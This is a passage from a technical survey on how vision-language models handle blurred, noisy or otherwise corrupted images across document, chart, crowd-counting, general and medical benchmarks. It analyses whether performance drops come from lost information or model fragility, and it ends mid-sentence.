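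Repairs can damage text, so it helps to choose them with the question in mind. Running all five repair tools in a random order on every WildDoc photograph lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's average score from 83.0 to 79.0. DocIntent used about one tool per photograph and raised the score to 84.3. Human experts who saw the question when choosing tools raised it to 84.5. Weaker models gained more, with GPT-5.2 rising from 62.9 to 69.5.

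These gains also help separate lost text from misread text. A repair tool receives only the photograph, so if a model reads an account number correctly after the repair, the evidence for it must already have been in the photograph. On the DocVQA photographs that GPT-5.2 judged unanswerable without repairs, its score rose from 41.9 to 64.6 with them, so much of its original loss came from failing to read text that was still there.

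A model's own judgement is still a poor label for legibility. Judging by the scores, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rated about half of the DocVQA photographs as needing repair, although people could answer nearly all of the questions they tried. Gemini scored 90.3 on the photographs it had rated this way when it had to answer without repairs. The comparison in step 3 has a similar weakness, because a repair tool might turn a blurred 3 into a crisp 8 and the model could accept this as an improvement.

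Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, looked for signs of misreading in a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers its layers produce while it answers a question about text. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these numbers whether the answer is correct. Each probe uses one layer, and the method combines the predictions from the five best layers by voting.

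Abstention accuracy is the share of questions on which the system either keeps a correct answer or withholds a wrong one. On OCRBench v2, a broad set of text-reading tasks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 41.8% because it rarely answered "I don't know", although the prompt invited it to. Probes raised the score to 78.9%. Withholding every answer would have scored 58.2%, so it is fairer to measure the improvement from that baseline, which gives about 21 points.

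The probes also worked when white boxes covered the text or noise was added to the image. But probes trained on one set of charts, maps and web pages averaged only 53.7% on the other datasets, barely better than chance.

A probe can warn a user that "60 mph" may be a misreading of "50 mph", which is useful whether the sign was illegible or the model misread a legible sign. It cannot distinguish these two cases, because its training labels record only whether the answer was right.

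## Degraded charts and counting questions

A chart shows its numbers as both text and shapes, and damage affects the two differently. Blur can make the axis labels illegible while the line still clearly rises. A reader can then still answer "Did sales grow?" but may not be able to answer "What were sales in 2019?" *ChartInsights* (2024) found this pattern when it damaged 35 charts in six ways and questioned GPT-4o about them. Median blur, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, lowered performance the most, by 16.8% on average, probably because it made the number labels unreadable. Performance did not fall on tasks about clusters and the overall distribution of the data.

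### One false statement out of five

In *Losing the Plot*, Shin, Sampson and colleagues (2025) introduced CHART NOISe, a test modelled on a question type from Korea's university entrance exam. Each question lists five statements about a chart, and the model must find the false one. ChatGPT and Gemini drafted questions for 100 complex charts, and the researchers revised those that were wrong or too easy. They then applied ten corruptions from the ImageNet-C family to the charts at severity 2 ("minor") and severity 4 ("major").

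The three models tested have all since been replaced by newer ones. The table shows how many of the 100 questions each model answered correctly at major severity. The numbers in brackets are how many replies flagged poor quality or asked for clarification.

| Corruption | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 76 | 88 |
| JPEG compression | 61 | 75 | 85 |
| Pixelation | 55 | 72 | 79 |
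| Motion blur | 49 (6) | 45 (25) | 77 |
| Defocus blur | 54 (20) | 51 (9) | 50 (11) |
| Gaussian blur | 45 (16) | 54 (11)* | 54 (11)* |
| Contrast | 63 | 57 (1)* | 57 (1)* |
| Impulse noise | 59 | 67 (2)* | 67 (2)* |

The starred entries for Claude and Gemini have the same score and number of flags in all three rows, and both models also score 70 under minor impulse noise. Gemini started 12 points ahead, so a copying error seems more likely than coincidence. The paper does not mention the matches or show which column would be wrong, so these entries can't support a comparison between the two models.

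With only 100 questions, a score near 60 is also uncertain by about 10 points either way. The difference between Claude's 75 under strong JPEG compression and its 76 on clean images is within that uncertainty.

Motion blur is more informative. It lowered Claude's score from 76 to 45, but Gemini still answered 77 questions correctly from the same blurred charts. Even if the 23 questions Gemini missed were unanswerable, Claude could still have answered at least 53 of the 76 it originally got right. So, leaving lucky guesses aside, at least 8 of the 31 points Claude lost were avoidable. The true figure is probably nearer 20, since Gemini lost only 11 points.

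The scoring also makes Claude's result look worse than it was. A reply counts as correct only if it picks out the false statement, so asking for a clearer chart scores no higher than inventing a value. If Claude gave no answer to the 25 questions it flagged, it got 45 of the other 75 right, or 60%. But not all the flags were justified. Gemini answered 77 of the 100 questions correctly, so its correct answers must include at least two of the 25 that Claude flagged, and probably many more.

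### Were the charts unreadable?

Shin and colleagues write that models often answered when charts were "indistinguishable to humans", which they treat as a sign of overconfidence. They also write that some distortions made charts nearly unsolvable for people. However, they report no test in which people tried to read the charts, so both remarks are only their impressions.

If the remarks are right, the answer key is also in doubt, but probably few charts were that bad. The lowest score in the table is 45, and random guessing would get about 20 questions right. Some of the false statements may be easy to spot without the chart, which could be checked with a run without images.

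The question format may also keep some questions answerable when the chart is degraded. A reader who can see that the line plainly rises can identify "exports fell" as the false statement without checking the other four. But if the false statement gives a value as 14.2 instead of 12.4, the answer depends on reading a few small digits.

Shin and colleagues suggest filtering out bad charts with ARNIQA, a neural network that rates image quality without the original for comparison. Its average ratings fell from clean to minor to major corruption, but they are a poor guide to how hard a chart is for the models. Strong JPEG compression and strong motion blur got almost the same rating (0.198 and 0.196), although Claude scored 75 with the compression and 45 with the blur. Strong pixelation got the lowest rating, yet Claude still scored 72 and Gemini 79. A filter strict enough to reject the motion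 blur would therefore also discard many charts that the models could read.

### Covering 7% of a chart

CHART NOISe also covers up to 7% of each chart with masks. The targeted version hides text found by a character-recognition program, along with the regions where an image model's attention is highest. Three random versions cover a similar area with a single block, a scattered grid or a patch in the corner.

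| What is covered | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 | 76 | 88 |
| Targeted regions | 60 | 65 | 76 |
| Random block | 67 | 68 | 87 |
| Random grid | 63 | 73 | 83 |
| Corner | 67 | 69 | 86 |

Targeted masks lowered each model's score by 10 to 12 points, while random masks lowered scores by about 4 points on average. Both kinds of mask covered a similar area, so most of the difference must come from which parts of the chart they hid. The models often answered without mentioning that part of the chart was missing.

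Some of the targeted loss probably comes from missing information, but the program chooses which regions to cover without using the question, so it may hide a legend that isn't needed for the answer. Researchers could use the program's exact record of covered pixels to check whether the evidence for each false statement was still visible, but Shin and colleagues do not report doing so.

### A chart benchmark that asked people

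Moured, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CHAOS*, did test people before fixing their severities. Forty-two participants saw one chart for each of ten kinds of damage, starting at the strongest of ten levels. If they couldn't interpret the chart, they moved down a level. Once they thought they could, they answered a question about it. The results set three severities:

- **Easy:** the strongest level at which at least 90% of participants could answer correctly
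- **Middle:** the level at which the largest number of participants succeeded
- **Hard:** the strongest level at which at least one participant succeeded

For warping, these were levels 3, 5 and 9, and only four people answered correctly at level 9. The team then applied the ten kinds of damage to ChartQA, a set of 2,500 questions about charts. Some of the accuracy scores, in percent, were:

| Model | Clean | Easy | Middle | Hard |
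|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 87.8 | 85.5 | 75.2 | 49.9 |
| GPT-4o | 72.5 | 69.9 | 62.4 | 45.5 |
| TinyChart | 83.6 | 77.9 | 57.5 | 28.5 |
| ChartInstruct | 66.6 | 38.4 | 27.4 | 16.6 |

ChartInstruct, a model trained specifically for charts, lost 28 points at the easy level, where Qwen2.5-VL lost only 2. ChartInstruct's loss must be almost entirely due to model fragility. The cause of losses at the hard level is much less clear, because one success among 42 people could be a lucky guess, and corruption severe enough that the other 41 fail may well have destroyed the answer in most charts.

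The levels also depend on the single chart that people saw for each kind of damage, and another chart in ChartQA might have smaller labels or thinner lines. Participants chose when to answer, so a cautious person who could have read the chart at level 8 but waited until level 6 makes it look less legible than it was.

Fading caused a different problem, because the chart still looked readable and participants did not realize that they had lost the colours they needed. They were asked for the number of arrivals in Botswana in 1996, but the green and purple lines had become hard to tell apart, and 75% answered incorrectly. With so few correct answers, no level of fading can have met the 90% rule as stated.

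ChartQA accepts a numerical answer within 5% of the reference. This is sensible for estimating the height of a bar but too lenient for years, since any answer from 1910 to 2110 counts as correct when the reference is 2010. Moured and colleagues also gave four models a black image in place of each chart, and the models still got 8% to 18% of the answers right. For example, they often named the main cause of death in the United States correctly from general knowledge.

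Newer models rely less on a degraded chart when they have another source. *Which Source Wins?* (Ghosh, Gupta and Wang, 2026) paired 229 charts with written reports that supported a different answer, then degraded one of the two. GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash both moved away from a degraded chart more than from a degraded report. Relying on the clearer source is reasonable, but the prompt required a single answer, so the models could not reply that the sources disagreed or that the chart was unreadable.

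### When two items become one

To answer a question about how many people are aboard a bus in a photograph, a viewer has to see where one head ends and the next begins, so the answer depends on the gaps between people as much as on the people.

Two bright points give the simplest case. A Gaussian blur of width σ turns each point into a smooth hill. If the points are equally bright and *d* pixels apart, the brightness along the line through them is proportional to

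$$f(x)=e^{-(x-d/2)^2/2\sigma^2}+e^{-(x+d/2)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

There are two peaks if *f* has a dip at the midpoint, *x* = 0, which means that its second derivative is positive there. That derivative has the same sign as *d*²/4 − σ². The dip therefore exists only when *d* is greater than 2σ, and at or below 2σ the two hills merge into a single peak. For points 6 pixels apart:

| Blur (σ, in pixels) | Depth of the dip between the peaks |
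|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 2.5 | 9% |
| 3 | none |

At σ = 3, a person would see one spot. But the image may still contain evidence of two, because blur spreads light out without changing the total. The merged spot has twice the light of a single point and is about 40% wider along one axis. Someone who knew what a single point looked like could work out that there were two, but anyone else couldn't distinguish them from one brighter, longer object.

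### Why a rough count can survive

Total brightness becomes less useful when the items differ, as people on a bus do. Suppose each item's brightness varies around a known average with a standard deviation of 20%, and the background is plain. Dividing the total brightness by the average gives an estimate of the count. For *n* items, its standard error is 0.2√*n*, so the error grows more slowly than the count:

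| True count | Standard error | Exactly right after rounding | Within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 79% | 79% |
| 25 | 1 | 38% | 87% |
| 100 | 2 | 20% | 99% |

With 100 items, the estimate is nearly always close but usually not exact. People do something similar when they judge the size of a crowd by how densely it fills a square. In real scenes, shadows, background objects and differences in size all add errors that don't average out.

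### Counting crowds

In *CrowdCC*, Hasan and Peng (2026) tested 26 crowd-counting models on 2,432 photographs with 23 corruptions at three severities. Unlike most benchmarks discussed so far, CrowdCC removes heads from the ground truth when a corruption leaves them no longer visible. Seven of the corruptions crop, warp or cover the image. Covering part of the scene with poles, banners and similar objects, for example, removed a median of 16% of the heads.

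The other 16 corruptions, including haze, darkness, noise and most kinds of blur, keep every head. Hasan and Peng describe a structured review of corrupted training images to confirm that the marked heads still had visible support, but they give no pass rate. They also scale some corruptions to how closely the crowd is packed, setting the width of the blur as a fraction of the image's median distance from a head to its three nearest neighbours.

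In one of the four datasets, ShanghaiTech A, this median spacing is typically 17 pixels, and the strongest far-field defocus has a width of 2.6 pixels. If that width is the σ of a Gaussian, point-like heads would merge only if they were 5.2 pixels apart or less, so a typical pair would stay separate. Heads at the back of a crowd may still merge, because they are closer together and this corruption blurs distant areas most.

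Far-field defocus did the most harm, raising the models' average error by 99%. This was mostly because of one dataset, ShanghaiTech B, where the error rose by 320%, compared with 22% to 29% in the other three. Models miscount its clean photographs by only about 8 people, so even a moderate increase in that error is a large percentage.

Crowd size matters in the same way. Hasan and Peng grouped the photographs into quarters by crowd size and found that corruption added 4.9 people to the average error in the sparsest quarter and 32.1 in the densest. As a share of the crowd, however, the error grew more in the sparsest quarter (8.7 percentage points) than in the densest (4.3). This pattern would be expected if rough counts survive corruption better in large crowds, although the photographs also differ in other ways.

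Four of the models mark the position of each head, which shows whether they miss heads or invent them. Under corruption, their recall fell by 0.052 and their precision by only 0.013, so they mostly missed heads. This could be because the corruption merged heads or made them invisible, or because the models overlooked heads that people can still see.

Comparing models shows that some of the errors were avoidable. CLIP-EBC is more accurate than CCST on the clean photographs of all four datasets. On corrupted photographs from UCF-QNRF, a dataset of very dense crowds, its average error rose from 91 people to 117, while CCST's rose from 96 to 107. Both models were given the same images, so information loss can't account for at least 10 people of CLIP-EBC's increase.

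### Vision-language models that count too many

Arnould, Khazem and Ali Mehenni (2025), in *BYO-Eval*, rendered chessboards with one to four pieces at five levels of blur. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout both counted more pieces as the blur increased, although merging items should make a model count too few. Arnould and colleagues suggest that blurred pixels merge into shapes that look like extra pieces.

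The models may also rely on what a chessboard usually holds. When Llama 4 Scout had to locate a piece on a 4 × 4 board, it often gave row or column 7, which exists only on a full-sized board. The small counts also bias the result upward, because a model that guesses when there is one piece will usually guess too high. When the items did hide one another, as with overlapping playing cards, both models counted too few.

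Expectations of this kind can even make blur helpful. *CounterCount* (2026) uses pictures of things with an unusual number of some part, such as legs, for which models tend to give the usual number. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by an average of 4.3 percentage points across 16 models. The blur radius was 48 pixels, enough to ruin most images, but the detail needed to answer the question stayed intact.

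Counting tests also need a baseline from undamaged images for each range of counts. On sharp chessboards, GPT-4.1 was right 94% of the time with one to four pieces but 54% with ten or more. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) likewise found that errors in undamaged images were small below 10 objects and grew rapidly beyond 30. If a model already miscounts 40 objects in a sharp image, a wrong answer on the blurred version is weak evidence that blur caused the error.

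### Scoring a count

Exact match treats 99 and 12 as equally wrong when the answer is 100. This is the right rule for a question about four pills, because the difference between three and four matters and people can see it. For a crowd, relative error (the size of the mistake divided by the true count) is better. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025) reports it alongside exact accuracy. ChartQA's 5% tolerance is equivalent to exact match for counts below 20 and starts allowing an error of one at 20, so it suits both small and large counts fairly well.

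A fixed tolerance still doesn't account for what the corruption did to the image. A benchmark could instead have people count from the corrupted photograph and accept any answer within their range. If everyone counts 12 passengers in the sharp picture of the bus, only 12 is right. But if their counts from the blurred version range from 10 to 14, a model that answers 11 has done about as well as a person could. This works only if the counts stay fairly close to the truth, since a range from 2 to 30 would mean people were guessing.

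Models can also be asked to estimate their own uncertainty. In *Know What You do not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) gave three older models 13 hard counting questions, such as how many birds are in a flock of 250 to 280. They used clean images and versions with noise, defocus blur or JPEG compression at five severities. Each model had to give its best guess and a 95% confidence range for the true number. The guesses were often reasonably close, but usually fewer than 25% of the ranges contained the answer. Severity made little difference because the ranges were already far too narrow on the clean images.

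Checking only whether the range contains the answer would reward a model for always replying "0 to 10,000". A standard rule for 95% ranges, on which lower scores are better, charges for width as well:

$$\text{score}=\text{width of the range}+40\times\text{distance from the range to the true count}$$

The score is the width of the range plus 40 times the distance from the true count to the nearest end of the range, and lower is better. The distance is zero if the range contains the true count. For 265 birds, a range of 240 to 290 scores 50. A range of 258 to 262 scores 4 + 40 × 3 = 124, although its centre is only five birds off. As an image gets worse, a model can keep its expected score low by widening its range, and giving a very wide range is close to answering "can't tell".

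The rule still needs a true count. One of the 13 questions asks how many bamboo trees a photograph shows, but the trunks are out of view and several branches may belong to the same tree. Nobody can count the trees even in the clean image, so the question has no valid answer at any corruption severity.

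## General vision-language benchmarks with corrupted images

General vision-language benchmarks mix questions that need little detail, such as identifying the animal in a photograph, with questions that need fine detail, such as reading a small sign. A corruption benchmark applies the same blur to both. Many of the questions are also multiple-choice, so a model can choose the right option even when the answer isn't visible in the image.

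*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) is one of the broadest tests of this kind. It uses 49 image changes, 42 of them at three severities and 7 (such as flips and greyscale) at a single setting, for a total of 133 settings. It covers 11 open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, nine of them in the main comparison. The models answer a sample of 869 questions from MMBench, which tests general perception and reasoning, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which tests specialist subjects and gives ten options per question. The questions, options and answers stay the same when the image changes. Saxena and colleagues report no check of whether people could still answer. A later conference version covers 15 models, including GPT-5.4-mini, and has the same main findings.

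### Visual gain and relative corruption error

To allow for questions that need no image, Saxena and colleagues also run each model with the image removed, which gives a no-image baseline. Visual gain (VG) is how much the clean image adds to that baseline, and relative corruption error (RCE) is the share of the gain that a corruption takes away:

$$\mathrm{VG}=\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{no image}}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{RCE}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{VG}}$$

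For one of the models, Qwen3-VL-4B, the worst of the 133 settings gives these results:

| | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 88.4% | 31.5% |
| Accuracy with no image | 40.2% | 24.4% |
| Visual gain | 48.2 points | 7.1 points |
| Worst fall | 26.3 points | 7.4 points |
| Relative corruption error | 55% | 104% |

The drop on MMMU-Pro is much smaller, but it cancels the model's entire gain from the image. An RCE above 100% means the model did worse with the corrupted image than with none, and Saxena and colleagues call such corruptions "truly adversarial". That term is too strong here, because the score with the corrupted image is only 0.3 points below the score with no image, a difference of one or two of the 532 questions.

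RCE is unreliable when the visual gain is small. On MMMU-Pro, Molmo2-4B and Molmo2-8B have the same worst fall, 5.6 points, but their visual gains are 12.0 and 7.4 points, so their RCEs are 47% and 76%. Averaged over all 133 settings, Qwen3-VL-4B has a negative RCE on MMMU-Pro (−6.8%), meaning that corruption slightly improved its score. This could be chance, because the average improvement is only about 0.5 points, or three questions, and every setting is compared with the same clean run. If the model was unlucky on three questions in that run, most corruptions would appear to help. Saxena and colleagues instead see the negative RCE as confirmation that the model barely uses the image.

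### Guessing among the options

The prompt calls for only a letter, so the model can't report that an image is unreadable. When the evidence is gone, it has to guess, and some guesses are right. The fall in accuracy therefore understates how many questions the corruption affected.

Suppose a model can no longer use the image for a share *u* of the questions. Its accuracy on these drops from *a*, its clean accuracy, to *g*, its accuracy when guessing. Then

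$$\text{fall}=u\,(a-g)\qquad\text{so}\qquad u=\frac{\text{fall}}{a-g}$$

If *g* equals the no-image baseline, *u* is the same as RCE. But *g* could well be different. A badly blurred photograph may still show a tennis court, which makes "a racket" the obvious answer to what the player is holding. For Qwen3-VL-4B's fall of 26.3 points on MMBench, the choice of *g* matters a great deal:

| How the model guesses | *g* | Share of questions affected |
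|---|---|---|
| At random among four options | 25% | 41% |
| As well as with no image | 40.2% | 55% |
| With help from the general scene | 60% | 93% |

None of these figures separates information loss from model fragility, because a model may fail on a corrupted image that people could still read easily.

Lucky guesses also add noise. At high severity on MMMU-Pro, an average of 4.5% of answers changed from right to wrong and 2.8% from wrong to right, so the net fall was only 1.7 points. On MMBench, the figures were 6.3% and 1.8%. Reporting the changes in both directions shows more clearly than the net fall how much the corruption affected the model's answers.

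### Mild glass blur and strong darkening

Saxena and colleagues conclude that current models are "semantically strong but spatially fragile". Their main example compares two changes on MMBench. Mild glass blur, which is hard to notice, lowers accuracy by 8.1 points on average. Strong darkening, which leaves a tenth of the original brightness, lowers it by only 1.6. (Another of their tables gives 4.0 points for the Qwen models alone, but this conflicts with their counts of changed answers, in which only about 3% of those models' answers went from right to wrong.)

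The darkened picture looks badly damaged, but much of the detail is still in the file, as with the dark photographs in MUSES. Two surfaces that were 30 grey levels apart are still 3 levels apart after darkening. The comparison therefore shows that a corruption's appearance is a poor guide to how much it harms a model, but not that models cope well when detail is missing.

The evidence for fragility is stronger for glass blur, because the models' scores improve as its severity rises. The average drop for the three Qwen models shrinks from 7.0 points at the mildest setting to 5.6 and then 4.1 at the strongest, and the drop for Gemma 3 shrinks from 10.7 to 8.2 and then 5.5. If the strongest setting contains no more detail than the mildest, at least 5.2 of the 10.7 points that Gemma 3 lost at the mildest setting were avoidable.

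A likely explanation is the pixel swapping in glass blur. Saxena and colleagues list only the width of the accompanying smoothing, from 0.5 to 1.3 pixels. If the swaps stay the same at every severity, wider smoothing would hide the ragged edges. This fits their suggestion that scrambled pixels disrupt the encoder, the part of the model that cuts the image into small patches and turns each into numbers. If the swaps get smaller as the smoothing gets wider, the explanation fails.

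Other results suggest that most MMBench questions don't depend on fine detail. The falls in accuracy, in points, were:

| Change | Setting | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | quality 20 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Downsampling | scale 0.15 | 4.9 | 9.7 |
| Pixelation | scale 0.2 | 6.1 | 13.0 |
| Elastic stretching | strength 180 | 25.3 | 26.3 |
| Upsampling | scale 6 | 28.7 | 30.6 |

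Downsampling to a scale of 0.15 keeps about 2% of the pixels and would shrink a 20-pixel route number to 3 pixels, yet the Qwen models lost only about a tenth of their visual gain. Most of the inherited answers must therefore still be recoverable from the small image, and the loss may come mainly from the few questions that depend on small text or objects.

### What does "upsample" do?

Upsampling does more harm than any other change on MMBench, with falls of 26 to 34 points. This is strange, because enlarging an image normally removes nothing. Saxena and colleagues blame artefacts from interpolation, the method that fills in the new pixels. But they describe the operation only by its scale (1.5, 3 or 6) and the word "interpolation", which leaves at least three possibilities:

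- The program enlarges the image and keeps all of it. The detail is then intact, and the fall is due to the model or to how the evaluation passes large images to it.
- The program shrinks the image and enlarges it again. This should do about as much harm as downsampling or pixelation, but the measured fall is two to six times as large.
- The program enlarges the image and crops it to the original size. At scales of 1.5, 3 and 6, this keeps 44%, 11% and 3% of the picture.

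Cropping fits the numbers best. The average drops of about 3, 16 and 31 points are roughly what one would expect if more and more of the relevant objects were outside the frame. Reasoning at length also made almost no difference at the strongest setting, where Qwen3-VL-8B scored 60.0% when answering directly and its "thinking" version scored 60.3%. If the program does crop the image, which could be checked quickly in the code, the largest effect in the benchmark is mostly information loss.

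Elastic stretching has a similar problem. The size of the movement depends on both the strength and the smoothness of the shifts, and Saxena and colleagues give only the strength. In a common version, which smooths random shifts with a Gaussian filter, a strength of 180 moves each pixel by about 5 pixels along each axis if the filter is 6 pixels wide, and by about 29 if it is 1 pixel wide. Most pictures would stay recognizable with the wider filter, and an answer such as "a dog", unlike a detection box, doesn't become wrong when the dog moves a few pixels. The narrower filter would turn small objects and text into scattered dots.

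### Changes that alter the right answer

Flipping an image or inverting its colours destroys no information, since repeating the operation restores the original. But it can change the correct answer. If a photograph shows a cup to the left of a plate, a horizontal flip puts the cup on the right, and "right" is then scored as wrong because the label still describes the original image.

Horizontal flips lowered accuracy on MMBench by 6.9 points, vertical flips by 10.3 and colour inversion by 10.1. Saxena and colleagues see the vertical-flip result as a sign that models rely on the usual orientation of things. This explanation is probably right for questions such as "What animal is this?", where flipping the image doesn't change the answer, but it doesn't apply to questions about above and below.

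Colour inversion turns a red car cyan and a black cat white, so the original labels for colour questions become wrong. The greyscale result can be used to estimate roughly how much this matters. Greyscale lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. If that whole drop came from colour questions, and accuracy on them fell from 90% to 40%, they make up about 6% of the sample. A model that correctly reports the colours in an inverted image would get nearly all of these questions wrong, which would lower overall accuracy by almost 6 points. Wrong labels could therefore explain more than half of the drop attributed to inversion.

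Style questions, which had the largest average fall of any MMBench category (5.3 points), may have the same problem. Glass blur can make a photograph look like a painting, and posterizing, which reduces an image to a few flat colours, can make it look like a print. The answer "photograph", inherited from the original image, may then no longer be the best description of the corrupted one.

These errors are easy to avoid. The program that flips an image could swap "left" and "right" in the answer key, and the evaluator could leave out colour questions when the corruption changes colours.

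### BENCH-C: choosing questions that react to corruption

MMBench contains many questions that hardly any corruption affects. BENCH-C, the benchmark from *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, removes them. Its makers start with 4,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks and run three small models on every image under 19 corruptions at five severities. For each question, model and corruption, they measure how much the answer varies across the severities:

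$$G=\frac{K}{K-1}\left(1-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k^2\right)$$

Here *K* is the number of options and π<sub>k</sub> is the share of the five severities at which the model picks option *k*. If the model always gives the same answer, *G* is 0. For the bus's route number, with the options 38, 33, 83 and 30, some possible results are:

| Answers at severities 1 to 5 | *G* |
|---|---|
| 38, 38, 38, 38, 38 | 0 |
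| 33, 33, 33, 33, 33 | 0 |
| 38, 38, 38, 33, 33 | 0.64 |
| 38, 38, 83, 33, 30 | 0.96 |

A question stays in the pool only if all three models change their answers under at least one corruption, which leaves 1,750 questions. Each remaining question's score is the average *G* plus a measure of how different the question and image are from those already chosen. The 849 questions with above-average scores form the final set.

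This procedure probably favours questions that depend on detail the corruption destroys. If the route number becomes illegible at severity 3, a model will read it at lower severities and guess from then on, which gives a high *G*. Pure guessing among four options gives an average *G* of 0.80. A model that misreads a legible number can produce the same pattern, so a high *G* can have either cause. The selection also raised the share of questions about maps, charts and web pages, which often depend on small text, and lowered the share about coarse perception.

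Only small models must find some of the chosen questions hard. The 13 models in the main test are mostly larger, and their answers also varied a lot, but this could again be due to either cause. BENCH-C reports no human check of whether the selected questions remain answerable. It warns that the benchmark doesn't estimate how often models fail in general. For the same reason, the benchmark can't show how much of a typical fall in performance is due to fragility.

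### A score for the model's confidence

BENCH-C also looks at how a model spreads its probability over the options. Its robustness alignment score (RAS) combines two quantities. *C* is the gap between the probability of the model's top answer and its correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). *S* measures how evenly the probability is spread, from 0 to 1. With Δ for the change from the clean to the corrupted image, and [*x*]<sub>+</sub> for *x* if it is positive and 0 otherwise,

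$$\mathrm{RAS}=-\Delta C-[\Delta C]_+[-\Delta S]_+-[\Delta S]_+[-\Delta C]_+$$

The second term penalizes a model for becoming both more wrong and more certain. The third gives less credit for an improvement that comes with more uncertainty. A higher score is better.

This works well if the answer is still visible. If it isn't, the score can punish sensible behaviour. Suppose a model gives "38" a probability of 94% on the clean image:

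| Top answer on the corrupted image | Probability | RAS |
|---|---|---|
| "38" | 94% | 0 |
| "38" | 28% | −0.66 |
| "33" | 28% | −0.22 |
| "33" | 94% | −0.88 |

When nobody can read the number, the appropriate response is to spread the probability almost evenly. But RAS scores this response lower than a confident guess that happens to be right. It also gives the uncertain model a lower score when its top guess is correct (−0.66) than when it is wrong (−0.22).

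### When corruption raises accuracy

BENCH-C reports that mild corruption can raise accuracy while making the probabilities less reliable. These gains must be limited to particular settings, because all 13 models lost accuracy on average, by 4 to 11.5 points. In total, 12.0% of answers went from right to wrong and 4.8% from wrong to right.

The choice of questions made gains more likely, because the models got 48% of the answers wrong on the clean images and corruption could turn some of those into right answers by chance. By contrast, Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, blurred 100 images from questions that two models had both answered correctly, so accuracy could only fall. It fell by 3 points for each model.

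*Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) argues that accuracy gains from corrupted images are real, and that some models do best on images people consider degraded. Saxena and colleagues found that slight darkening or noise raised MMBench accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, which they say may be random variation.

As with the repair tools for document photographs, a real gain would still mean that the model had been failing to use evidence already in the image.

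### Coarse and fine questions about the same image

In *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter*, Bucarelli, Wani and colleagues (2026) ask several questions about each image under 78 corruptions, so that they can compare easy and hard questions on the same photograph. The questions range from "is there a cup?" to "what colour is the cup left of the chair?". They find that corruption changes the log-probability of the right answer more for finer-grained questions.

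This is what we would expect from information loss, but "finer" here mostly means more complex. The question about the cup's colour requires the model to find a chair, find the right cup and judge its colour, and an error at any step changes the answer. The colour is no smaller a detail than the cup. Isolating the effect of size would require equally simple questions about large and small things, such as the colour of the bus and the colour of a passenger's hat.

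Bucarelli and colleagues found clearer evidence of fragility in the same study when they added polite filler to each question, asking the model to read carefully and answer directly. On the 8-billion-parameter models, this reduced the variance of the changes by 70% to 81%, although the image and the content of the question stayed the same. Part of the reduction comes from the measurement scale, because the right answer started with a much higher probability under the longer prompts. But accuracy on corrupted images also improved, and lost information can't explain the errors that the new wording fixed.

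Models can also lose fine detail after the encoder has captured it. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trained simple classifiers on the encoder outputs of several older models. For LLaVA-NeXT, the classifier named dog breeds with 90.4% accuracy, but the model's own answers were right only 31.0% of the time. For everyday objects, the figures were 97.3% and 94.1%. Because the model often named the wrong breed even on these clean images, a wrong answer on a blurred image is weak evidence that the blur removed the detail needed to identify the breed.

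*Revisiting Visual Corruptions in LVLMs* (Qiu, Kan and He, 2026) offers an alternative to the "spatial fragility" account by sorting corruptions according to whether they damage shape or texture. Its method changes only how output words are selected, requires no further training, and improves results on several robustness benchmarks. Those gains must come from evidence that the corrupted images still contained.

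*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* (Qiu, Kan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark, tests 34 capabilities under each of 40 corruptions. Scores for each capability are more useful than one average because they can show whether a model loses points on reading or on recognizing objects. They still need to be broken down by the size of the text or object in the image, since "reading" covers both a shop sign that fills the frame and the route number on a distant bus.

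## Medical images degraded until a model should decline to answer

Most of the general benchmarks make a model choose an option even when the image is unreadable. In medicine, a confident guess from a poor scan could lead to the wrong treatment, so several studies test whether models decline to answer as medical images get worse.

In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) ask the same question about an image as it is degraded from clean to black. They use three datasets: VQA-RAD (yes-or-no questions about radiology images), APTOS (photographs of the retina, which the model grades for damage from diabetes) and HAM10000 (photographs of skin lesions, which the model diagnoses). Every question lists its possible answers and an "I don't know" option.

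### From a clean image to a black one

The procedure has five steps:

1. The model answers each question with the clean image. Hao and Floresca keep only the questions that it answers correctly and confidently, which means that the entropy of its probabilities over the options is below 0.30 nats. If only two options get any probability, the top one needs about 91%.
2. They sample up to 64 of these questions for each correct answer, so that no single diagnosis dominates.
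3. They add Gaussian noise or blur to each image at 13 increasing levels. Level 14 is a black image.
4. At every level, they record whether the model answers correctly, answers wrongly or declines.
5. They look for the first level at which the share of confident, correct answers falls to what a constant guess would score. This level is the boundary.

A program that always gave the most common answer would score 50% on the VQA-RAD sample, 25% on APTOS and 18.5% on HAM10000. Hao and Floresca call any answer at the boundary a "mirage", even if it is correct.

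Only one of the three models they tried, MedGemma, had enough usable questions. It passed the first step on 33% to 59% of each dataset, which gave a sample of 730. LLaVA-Med was too uncertain about almost everything and had 24 usable questions. Ovis had none, since it declined nearly all the retina and radiology questions even with clean images. MedGemma's results at the boundary were:

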